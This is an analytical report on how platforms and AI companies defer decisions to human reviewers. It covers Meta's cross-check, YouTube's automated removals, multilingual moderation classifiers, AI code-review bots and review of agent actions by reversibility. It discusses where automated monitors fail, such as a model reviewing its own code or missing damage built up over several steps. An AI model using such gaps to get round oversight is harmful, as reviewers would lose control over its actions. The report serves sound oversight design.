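Social media companies were passing doubtful cases to human reviewers long before AI companies built monitors for agents. In the early 2020s, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. Even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day, according to the *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022 by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions.

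Large platforms use broadly similar pipelines. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes classifiers that leave a post up, take it down or send it to a person. Posts classified with high confidence as breaking the rules are removed automatically, and uncertain ones join a queue for human review. Meta puts severe violations and fast-spreading posts first, rather than reviewing in order of arrival, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, because a threat seen by a million people matters more than spam that nobody reads. For posts with many views or a high potential for harm, Meta can ask several reviewers and follow the majority. Users can appeal against a removal, which creates a second queue.

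### Flagged posts that stayed up

Cross-check is Meta's programme for avoiding wrongful removals. The version the Board examined gave extra human review to some posts that Meta's systems or reviewers had already judged to break the rules. These posts stayed fully visible while awaiting that review.

One queue was for users on a list, which had about 660,000 entries in October 2021. The list included politicians, journalists, celebrities and businesses that advertised heavily with Meta. The other queue, which Meta introduced in 2021, was open to posts from anyone. An algorithm chose posts for it based on the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the probability that the flag was wrong, the expected reach and the identity of the poster.

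| | Listed users | Posts selected by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers had time left |
| If nobody reviewed the post | It stayed up indefinitely | Meta removed it after two to four days |
| Share of reviewed posts that reviewers found harmless | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 70% to 80% |

Meta's target for the first extra review of a listed user's post was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. A final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post spent 222 days in the queue.

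Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views soon after it goes up. If a post's daily views halve every day, removing it after five days prevents only 3% of the views it would ever get. According to press reports cited by the Board, the footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without that person's consent. The video stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and had 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram.

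Having several review stages also made posts more likely to stay up. A listed user's post could go through four more reviews after the initial flag, and a finding of "no violation" at any stage ended the process. If each of four reviewers independently recognised 90% of violating posts, all four would agree to remove only 66% of them. Adding reviewers makes a system more lenient if any one of them can release a case, but stricter if any one can block it.

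Both queues received more posts than reviewers could handle, and listed users' posts took priority. Because of the shortage of reviewers, prominent people's violating posts stayed up longer, while other users' posts came down when the time for review ran out. If those removed posts were like the ones reviewers reached, 70% to 80% of the removals were mistakes. The true share may have been lower, because reviewers gave priority to the posts that the algorithm ranked highest, and the ranking depended partly on how likely the flag was to be wrong.

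Meta judged cross-check by its overturn rate, the share of posts that the extra reviewers found harmless. But that rate measures how often reviewers disagreed with the original decision, not how often they were right. A reviewer who was reluctant to annoy a big advertiser would have raised the overturn rate and made the programme look more useful. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked the accuracy of these decisions.

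Meta replied to the Board that it already removed some extremely severe posts while they awaited review, and would continue to. It promised to eliminate the backlog for listed users, and agreed that it shouldn't do this by artificially raising the threshold for review. It also said it would explore a time limit for their posts during surges.

By mid-2023 Meta reported that it had cleared that backlog, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023). For 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023, resolution time was 96% lower than in the second half of 2022. A cut of that size would reduce five days to about five hours. The figure excludes the other 10% of cases, which would probably include any post that waits for months.

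### Removal without review at YouTube

YouTube had to choose a default outcome for a large share of its queue in 2020, when the pandemic sent many of its reviewers home. Its automated systems normally flag videos for people to judge, and reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). YouTube chose to let software remove more videos without review rather than flag only what the remaining reviewers had time to judge, which would have left more harmful videos up.

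| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | About 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal counts come from Tubefilter (2020), and the numbers of appeals and second-quarter reinstatements come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube wrote in a post that removals more than doubled, but these counts show a rise of 87%.

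The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals. This is roughly the minimum error rate, because most uploaders never appealed. If uploaders appealed one in ten wrongful removals, and YouTube reversed all of those, then about 1.6 million removals were wrongful, or 14%. The 50% success rate of appeals isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate either, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

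YouTube reduced the harm from wrongful removals by not issuing strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for most videos it removed without human review. In the earlier calculation of when to defer, this lowers B, the harm from wrongly blocking a harmless case, which makes it reasonable to block more. The company also accepted lower accuracy where it thought missing a harmful video was most serious. Removals of videos its systems suspected of violent extremism or of endangering children more than tripled.

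By September 2020 YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers. According to Tubefilter, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people. This doesn't show that YouTube made the wrong choice in an emergency. We can't tell from the counts how many of the extra 5.3 million removals were correct, and people may also have uploaded more videos during lockdown.

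### Meta demands more confidence

In January 2025 Meta set out to remove less content. It had estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024, excluding large spam attacks, may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, sometimes required several layers of review before a removal, and turned off systems that made too many mistakes. It kept searching for illegal and severe content, but relied more on users' reports to find milder violations.

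Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the next quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 75%.

A company can make fewer mistakes just by removing fewer posts. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that acting on more content with the same precision (the share of removals that are correct) leads to more mistakes. If a platform removes 1,000 posts with 85% precision, 150 of those removals are mistakes. If it then removes 500 posts with the same precision, it makes 75 mistakes, but it also removes 425 fewer posts that broke the rules.

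Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Removals for bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Changes to the rules themselves may account for part of these declines.

Precision also seems to have improved. Meta's December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Its first global figures, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If precision in the United States had risen from 85% to 91%, mistakes per removal would have fallen by 40%. For the total number of mistakes to fall by 75%, Meta would also have had to remove nearly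 60% fewer posts.

Meta uses prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content, to measure the harm that gets through. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, and the clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
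| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label the samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Events in the world |

The share roughly tripled over 18 months, to about one view in 500. The higher thresholds can't be blamed for all of that increase, because Meta also changed its measurements during that time, and wars or attacks produce more violent footage. The best evidence of a trade-off is from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta said that violent content had increased "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". It then took further steps to limit the increase.

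Later figures may be harder to interpret. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (March 2026) that it would use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. If the AI system that measures violations misses the same kinds of violations as the systems that remove them, some harmful posts will stay up without raising the measured prevalence.

### Appeals reveal only one kind of mistake

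Appeals, like complaints about AI checkers, are one-sided. They can correct false alarms but not misses, because nobody appeals against a decision to leave their own harmful post up, although other users may report it.

Anthropic's account bans show the same limits. Anthropic says in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, coincidentally the same as the number of videos YouTube removed in its record quarter.

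| | YouTube, April to June 2020 | Anthropic, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals or bans | 11.4 million videos | 11.4 million accounts |
| Appeals | 325,000 (2.9%) | 398,000 (3.5%) |
| Decisions reversed | 161,000 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 50% | 11% |
| Reversals as a share of removals or bans | 1.4% | 0.4% |

Anthropic may have made fewer mistakes, or its reviewers may have been harder to persuade. The people who appealed may also have differed. Someone who opened hundreds of accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal each ban, and many such accounts would lower the share of bans that Anthropic reverses. Some appeals may also concern bans from before January. The 11% is therefore no better than YouTube's 50% as an estimate of how many decisions were wrong.

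The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. It also forbids them from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone. Meta now publishes its own figures twice a year to fit the Act's timetable, and Anthropic reports on the features of Claude.ai that the Act covers. These disclosures can make wrongful removals easier to study, but an error rate for removals doesn't measure how much harmful content stayed up.

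### Fewer people in the queue

The rule about complaints matters more as platforms replace moderators with AI. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. RTÉ reported that Meta says it will rely less on outside contractors. Meta's own experts will continue to write the policies and train and evaluate the AI systems, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

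TikTok is making a similar change, and some of the moderators it dismissed are contesting it, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that layoffs in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds of workers, and that the platforms are also moving some of the work elsewhere.

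Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they act against violating content, and find 10% more violations. But Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

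Both accounts could be true. Suppose people make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language. An AI system makes mistakes on 8% of posts in the languages it handles well, which make up 95% of posts, and on 20% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 8.6%, which is 14% lower than people's, but users of the other languages encounter twice as many mistakes as before. Meta's average is consistent with this pattern, though the employees' accounts don't show how common such cases are.

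Moderation can also harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Harrison Dupré writes that Sama, which long moderated content for Meta in Africa, has been called a "sweatshop" over its treatment of poorly paid staff. A settlement and press reports can't establish how many moderators become ill, or how much distress affects their accuracy. But they are reason enough to consider reviewers' health, as well as their time, when deciding how much a safety checker should defer.

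Automation can reduce total exposure to disturbing material while making each remaining job worse. Since early 2025, Meta has used large language models to take posts that are very likely harmless out of the review queue. Suppose a moderator reads 500 posts a day, 50 of which break the rules. If a model clears half of the harmless posts and the moderator still reads 500 a day, about 91 of them will break the rules. The moderator may catch a larger share of these, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common, but will also see nearly twice as much disturbing material. Staff who review flagged chatbot conversations about violence or child abuse would face the same trade-off.

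### The same post in another language

Deferral can affect some users more than others even when a platform applies the same thresholds to everyone. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested this by producing versions of hateful and non-hateful English posts in Tamil and in a mixture of Tamil and English. Many multilingual people write in such mixtures, often spelling Tamil words in Latin letters.

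The researchers trained a multilingual language model to recognise hate speech in English. This classifier allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.8 and sent the rest to review. The researchers had chosen these thresholds on 738 English posts to minimise reviews while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They then tested the same thresholds on 3,017 posts in all three versions.

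| Version | Sent to review | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.8% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Tamil and English mixed | 29.7% | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| Tamil | 63.7% | 0.9% | 6.0% |

The classifier made a different decision on about a quarter of the posts when they were in mixed language rather than English. For example, it allowed the English version of a plain statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous group, but flagged the mixed-language version. Of the harmless posts it allowed in English, it sent about a third to review in mixed language.

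The classifier allowed the fewest hateful posts in Tamil because it decided so few Tamil posts, so that measure alone would make it look safest in Tamil. Suppose 10% of a platform's posts are in Tamil and the rest in English. At these deferral rates, Tamil posts would make up 34% of the review queue, so the platform would need many more Tamil-speaking reviewers than if it hired in proportion to posts. Without them, Tamil speakers' harmless posts would wait longer if the platform held deferred posts, and hateful posts in Tamil would stay up longer if it didn't. Meta told the Board that in the cross-check programme, reviewers who were not native speakers handled some languages with translation tools and software that highlighted slurs.

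Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried sending a post to review whenever the classifier made different decisions on its English and mixed-language versions. This cut the share of harmless mixed-language posts the classifier flagged from 10.4% to 4.6%, and cut the share of hateful ones it allowed to 0.3%. But it raised the review rate from 29.7% to 35.5%, and a real platform would first have to translate each post reliably.

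The exact rates shouldn't be applied to real platforms. Software generated the mixed-language posts, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of them as faulty. They studied one pair of languages and did not retrain the classifier or adjust its thresholds for Tamil, which a platform could do. Another classifier they tried sent every post to review, whether it was in English or mixed language. The study still shows why an operator should measure deferral rates separately for each language. AI companies have the same reason, since people also write to chatbots in mixed languages.

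### Posts can be restored, but some actions can't be undone

YouTube could remove videos first and restore some of the wrongly removed ones later. Holding an agent's action is often reversible too, since the user can approve it later. But it can be more disruptive, because the agent's next step may depend on the held action, while a person with one post on hold can still write another.

Agents differ most from posts when a harmful case gets through. A harmful post does more damage with each view, so even a late removal prevents some of it, but a command that deletes a database without a backup does all its damage at once. Cross-check left flagged posts up until someone confirmed the violation, and doing the same with such commands would be much more dangerous. Meta's practice of removing the most severe posts before the extra review suits such commands better. When an action is easy to reverse,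 such as an edit to a file with a saved earlier version, an operator can reasonably let the agent continue and review the action afterwards.

AI companies already give some verified customers weaker checks and, like Meta, have commercial reasons to keep large customers happy. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta publish clear criteria for its lists of trusted users, audit the lists regularly and remove business partners who often broke the rules. The same measures would make sense for an AI company's list of verified accounts.

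Platforms can also measure what they miss more easily than auditors of AI agents can. If 0.2% of views are of violating content, a random sample of 1,500 views has a 95% chance of including at least one. In the earlier examples of AI agents, auditors would need to read tens of thousands of allowed actions for the same chance. Harmful actions would also be harder to recognise than graphic images, because whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user wanted.

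## What has automated code review shown?

Software companies have also long used tools that flag possible problems and leave people to decide what to do. A review bot checks a pull request (a proposed code change) before a developer merges it into the main code base. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) describes a popular bot on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The bot runs when someone opens or updates a pull request, sends each changed file to a language model, and posts the reply beside the code. The developer can then fix the code, dismiss the comment, or merge the change anyway.

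Each comment in effect defers a decision, and the change usually goes ahead by default because a comment alone doesn't block it. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every pull request inside the company but do not approve any, whereas GitHub's reviewer agent can approve them. A project that counts the bot's approval could merge a change that no person has approved.

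### Why developers ignored correct warnings

Before language models, review bots relied on static analysis, which looks for known kinds of error in code without running it. Google's Tricorder system showed the resulting warnings during code review, with a button to mark a warning "not useful". According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), the company's engineers could switch off an analysis if about 10% or more of its warnings were unhelpful. They counted a warning as an "effective false positive" if a developer saw it and did nothing useful about it, even if it was technically correct.

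Facebook's engineers found that it also mattered when developers saw a warning. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes running an analyser called Infer overnight and giving developers a list of the problems it found. Developers fixed almost none of them. When the engineers showed Infer's warnings during the review of a new change, developers fixed over 70%. During review, the person who wrote the code still remembers how it works, whereas acting on a list means leaving the current task to return to old code.

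The analysis was the same in both cases, so an operator can't predict from a checker's accuracy what will happen to the cases it passes on. But the 70% is the share of warnings that developers acted on, and it doesn't measure how many bugs Infer missed.

### When is a comment worth making?

OpenAI has trained a code reviewer as part of Codex. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the company's researchers give a rule for when the reviewer should speak up. It should look for findings that maximise

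P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here C_saved is the cost that a correct comment saves, C_verification is the cost of a person checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage if the comment is wrong. Call these S, V and F, and let p be the probability that the comment is correct. The expression is positive, and the comment worth making, when

p > (V + F)/(S + F)

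Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm does damage worth another ten.

| Possible problem | Time saved by catching it | Comment if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a note to other programmers | 4 minutes | Never |
| Ordinary bug | 2 hours | 12% |
| Flaw that could destroy customers' data | 10,000 minutes | 0.15% |

If false alarms did no further damage, the limit would be V/S. This is the same as R/L, the lower limit for deferring to a perfect reviewer, since both are the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss.

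Under the rule, a reviewer should comment on the most serious flaw in the table even when the reviewer is almost certainly wrong, so the rule doesn't by itself lead to fewer false alarms. But a bot that commented whenever the rule allowed could post more than 600 comments for each real flaw, and developers would soon stop reading them. F must therefore be higher than ten minutes, because each false alarm also makes people less likely to read the next comment.

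In automated code review, OpenAI accepted a modestly lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms. Its researchers argue that people will bypass a "slow, noisy, or cumbersome" system, much as users of coding agents bypass permission prompts. They let the automated checks that help train code-writing models be oversensitive, because false alarms there don't take up anyone's attention.

Google's 10% limit and OpenAI's preference for precision suit everyday bugs better than rare, severe harm. A reviewer that must be right nine times out of ten could not report a flaw that had a 50% chance of exposing every customer's records.

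### What happens to the comments

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

Neither percentage is the share of comments that were correct. A developer in a hurry may ignore a good comment, and one who passes every comment back to a coding agent may end up with unnecessary changes. The seven-point gap could mean the comments on Codex's code were slightly worse, or that people care less about polishing code they didn't write.

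Another OpenAI test suggests that code written by Codex is harder for the reviewer to check. The test measured the share of known problems the reviewer found with different computing budgets. The reviewer consistently found a larger share in code written by people, and its performance on model-written code dropped faster when it had less time to reason. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so one possible cause is that they miss the same kinds of problems. The test can't show whether this is the cause, because it includes only problems that people had already confirmed.

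The other 64% of Codex's pull requests received no comment. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. The danger of doing so depends on how much a bot misses in the pull requests it doesn't comment on.

### How many bugs do the bots find?

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured this with bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. People had caught half of the bugs during review and found the rest only after merging. The researchers gave each AI reviewer the original change without telling it that there was a bug. Three language models then compared the reviewer's comments with the known bug and decided by majority vote whether any comment had identified it.

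The best reviewer ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It ranked its comments by severity, so the researchers could work out how much a developer would catch by reading only the first few.

| Comments read | Bugs people had caught before merging | Bugs people had found only after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 68.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first three comments. This is good evidence that a bot can rank its comments well enough for people to start at the top and stop early. This ability is recent. The first five comments caught 71.9% of bugs across both kinds with Opus 5 in July 2026, up from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 in February.

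The second column of results matters more for safety because it covers bugs that people had already missed. The best bot found 64.2% of them. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and this bot together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs. Half of the bugs in the test were ones people had caught and half were ones they had missed, so the calculation counts all of the first half and 64.2% of the second. This is only right if people review code just as carefully once they have a bot. If they stopped reviewing altogether, the catch rate would fall to 71.9%.

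People may also spend their attention differently. In a controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

The bots' detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private code bases at one company. One reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. It also leaves out bugs that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher than these figures suggest.

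### Faster reviews by the same reviewer

Results from working projects are harder to interpret than benchmark results. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into three periods: before AI reviewers, with language models that comment on a change, and with agents that can also search the code base and run tools.

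Review time here is the number of days from opening a pull request to a decision, per thousand lines changed. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, it fell from 8.5 days before AI to 6.0 in the agent period. In projects that moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. Projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models showed no significant change.

Dividing review time by the size of the change can make reviews look faster than they are. If a change doubles in length and takes just as long to review, the measure halves. Agents in the first two groups tended to review larger changes. However, reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were less likely to take more than two days in total, so some of the speedup is probably real.

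Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, which they judged by "review smells", or warning signs in the review process. These include an empty description, a change of over 500 lines and a single reviewer who handles at least half of an author's pull requests. In the two AI periods, 69% to 76% of human-only reviews had at least one smell, while the share was 78% to 94% for most kinds of review that involved AI.

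Most of the difference came from the single-reviewer smell. A bot that reviews every pull request triggers it automatically, so the increase doesn't show that reviews got worse. It does point to a risk, because the bot can overlook the same problems in every change. But smells are not defects, and the study didn't measure whether more bugs reached users.

The researchers also report that when an agent reviews a change first, it typically summarises the change, and a person then adds one short comment. In one example, a reviewer wrote that they could not reproduce the bug but that the fix looked "very reasonable", and the project merged it.

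AI systems increasingly write the code that AI tools review. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. AI tools had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number reviewed by AI each quarter grew from under 100 in early 2025 to around 80,000 by that summer.

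In 84% of the reviewed cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. This may weaken the check, since models tend to share mistakes. However, one product can run several models, and two products can use the same one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified AI activity by the signatures that tools leave, so they will have missed some of it. They recorded who reviewed what, but not whether the reviews were right or whether a person also read the code.

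### Twice the output and no more reversions

The closest look at overload comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By this method, AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The company's overall output per developer doubled, but the researchers can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

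| | Before the rise in output | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the rise, the company now had 310, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. At the rates in the table, the number with no human review would have grown from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment from 39 to about 65. People were doing more real reviewing than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

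Careful review never fully returned to its earlier speed. Among pull requests that received written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours before the rise, 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 hours in 2026. Among all merged pull requests, the slowest tenth took at least about 66 hours at the peak. That figure later fell because more changes skipped the queue for careful review, not because the queue moved faster. Late in the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes.

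The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if overloaded reviewers had simply let more bad code through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against the idea that doubling reviewers' load makes code quality collapse.

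This may be because the bots caught what people no longer looked for, because reviewers picked the riskiest changes to read, or because human comments had seldom prevented the kind of fault that leads to a reversal. The study can't separate these explanations, and it covers one company with generous AI budgets and many new code bases.

### Do reversions measure safety?

A team reverts a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. The team can instead keep the change and write a fix, which is easier when an agent can write it in minutes. He and colleagues estimate that heavier AI use multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. If many repaired new faults, the problem would not have shown up in the reversion rate.

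The number of reversions can also grow while the share of changes reverted stays steady. Estimated reversions per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, though output rose faster. Customers' risk of losing data depends on how many faults a company releases in a month, and releasing more good changes alongside them doesn't reduce that risk.

Rare harm barely affects the reversion rate. Suppose a company reverts 2% of its changes, and one change in 10,000 contains a flaw that could destroy customers' data. If such flaws became twice as common and the company found and reverted every one, the rate would rise from 2.00% to 2.01%. Nobody would notice, and a flaw that stayed hidden for a year would not appear in the figures. He and colleagues say that reversions miss defects and incidents, and that they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

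### How often does nobody else look?

A review comment can't stop a change that was merged into the main code base before anyone read the comment. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full pull-request histories of projects in a public dataset of agent activity. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written changes that these projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for changes written by people.

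The person who reviews an agent's work is often the one who asked for it. Agarwal and colleagues found that only that developer had examined 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The equivalent figure for pull requests written by people was 21.5%. Agents' code appears to get more independent scrutiny than people's code if this counts as review, and less if it counts as authors checking their own work. The developer knows what the change is for, which an outsider may not, but also wants to see it finished.

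Other studies count different things. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, though these included many that projects never merged. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) counted changes merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) checked whether the same account submitted and merged a change, which can happen even after someone else has approved it.

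| What the study counted | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the responsible developer examined it (Agarwal and colleagues) | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| No recorded human review, same projects (from Duma and colleagues' counts) | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Merged within two minutes without review or comment (*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*) | 9.6% | 2.9% |
| Merged by the account that submitted it (*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*) | 77.5% | 57.6% |

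The result in the second row depends heavily on which projects are counted. Across all the projects Duma and colleagues studied, 84% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded human review. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, the share was 70%, almost the same as for those written by people. Much of the apparent neglect of agents' code therefore comes from projects that use agents and review little. People did comment differently on agents' code, though. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people.

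The decline to 14% may not hold everywhere either. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, a preview of an index of agent activity, found no human reviewer on 54.5% of merged agent-written changes in July and August 2026. That sample had only 268 pull requests and drew on different projects, so it can't show that the trend has reversed.

The decline can be consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that reviewers of agents' code became more lenient with experience, though the two seem to conflict. A project can ask for human review on more changes while each reviewer reads less of them. Records don't show how much anyone read. They include an approval clicked without looking, but may omit a developer's study of every line before opening a pull request.

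Few projects have decided in advance which of an agent's changes a person must read. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found a stated policy on agents' contributions in only 7 of 316 repositories.

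## How can deferral be kept useful?

Human review is most useful for actions that could do serious damage and can't be undone. An operator can send people only those actions and leave the rest to automated checks. For example, a person would review a command that wipes a customer database, even if it is probably legitimate, but not an edit to a file with a saved earlier version.

### Severe actions that can't be undone

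Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to assess 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Only 0.8% of the calls, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, the company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would have about 800 irreversible ones, and staff with time to review 6,000 carefully could read them all. Many of the 800 would be trivial, so deferring only those with severe consequences would shorten the queue further.

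Reviewers would also see harmful actions more often. If 12 of the day's 20 harmful actions were among the 800, 1.5% of the queue would be harmful, compared with 0.03% of the cautious checker's queue. That should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

The rule only works if the operator can tell which actions are irreversible. Claude judged each tool call on its own, so it could have missed damage that builds up over several steps. Suppose an agent turns off a database's backups on Monday and overwrites the database on Tuesday. Each step looks reversible, but together they destroy the data. The 0.8% figure may also understate the share of irreversible actions at many companies, since nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where saved versions are common. An agent that sends emails or makes payments all day would take far more irreversible actions.

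### Hold the risky actions and undo the others

Sorting actions by reversibility also gives the operator a sensible default for cases nobody has reviewed. Irreversible actions wait for a decision, and reversible ones go ahead after the system saves a copy of whatever they change.

Suppose 600 of the cautious checker's 60,000 deferred actions are irreversible, including 12 of the 18 harmful ones. The table shows what happens to those 12 if careful reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions they are shown.

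| Arrangement | Irreversible harmful actions that get through, of 12 | Actions left on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Review a random 6,000, allow the rest | 10.9 | 0 |
| Review a random 6,000, hold the rest | 0.1 | 54,000 |
| Hold and review the 600 irreversible ones, allow the rest | 1.2 | 0 |

The third arrangement prevents most of the irreversible harm without stopping the company's work. But the other six harmful actions still take effect, and staff can undo them only if someone notices the damage. If staff spent their remaining 5,400 reviews on a random sample of the reversible actions, they would find about one of these harmful actions every two days.

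Undoing an action also becomes harder with time. If an agent builds a week of work on a bad edit, all of it may need redoing. Restoring a file doesn't help if a stranger has already copied its contents, so an operator should treat anything that exposes private data as irreversible.

### Ask about the plan

An agent may run 60 commands to complete one task. A user with two minutes for oversight could spend two seconds on each command or the full two minutes on the plan. The plan is easier to judge because it describes the purpose of the work in ordinary language. Users reject plans much more often than single commands, although that doesn't prove they catch more of the dangerous ones.

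People already supervise the individual steps of long tasks less closely. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users of Claude Code rely more on interrupting the agent, which they do in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

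The agent can also raise questions about the plan. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asked for approval of an action only 11% of the time. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

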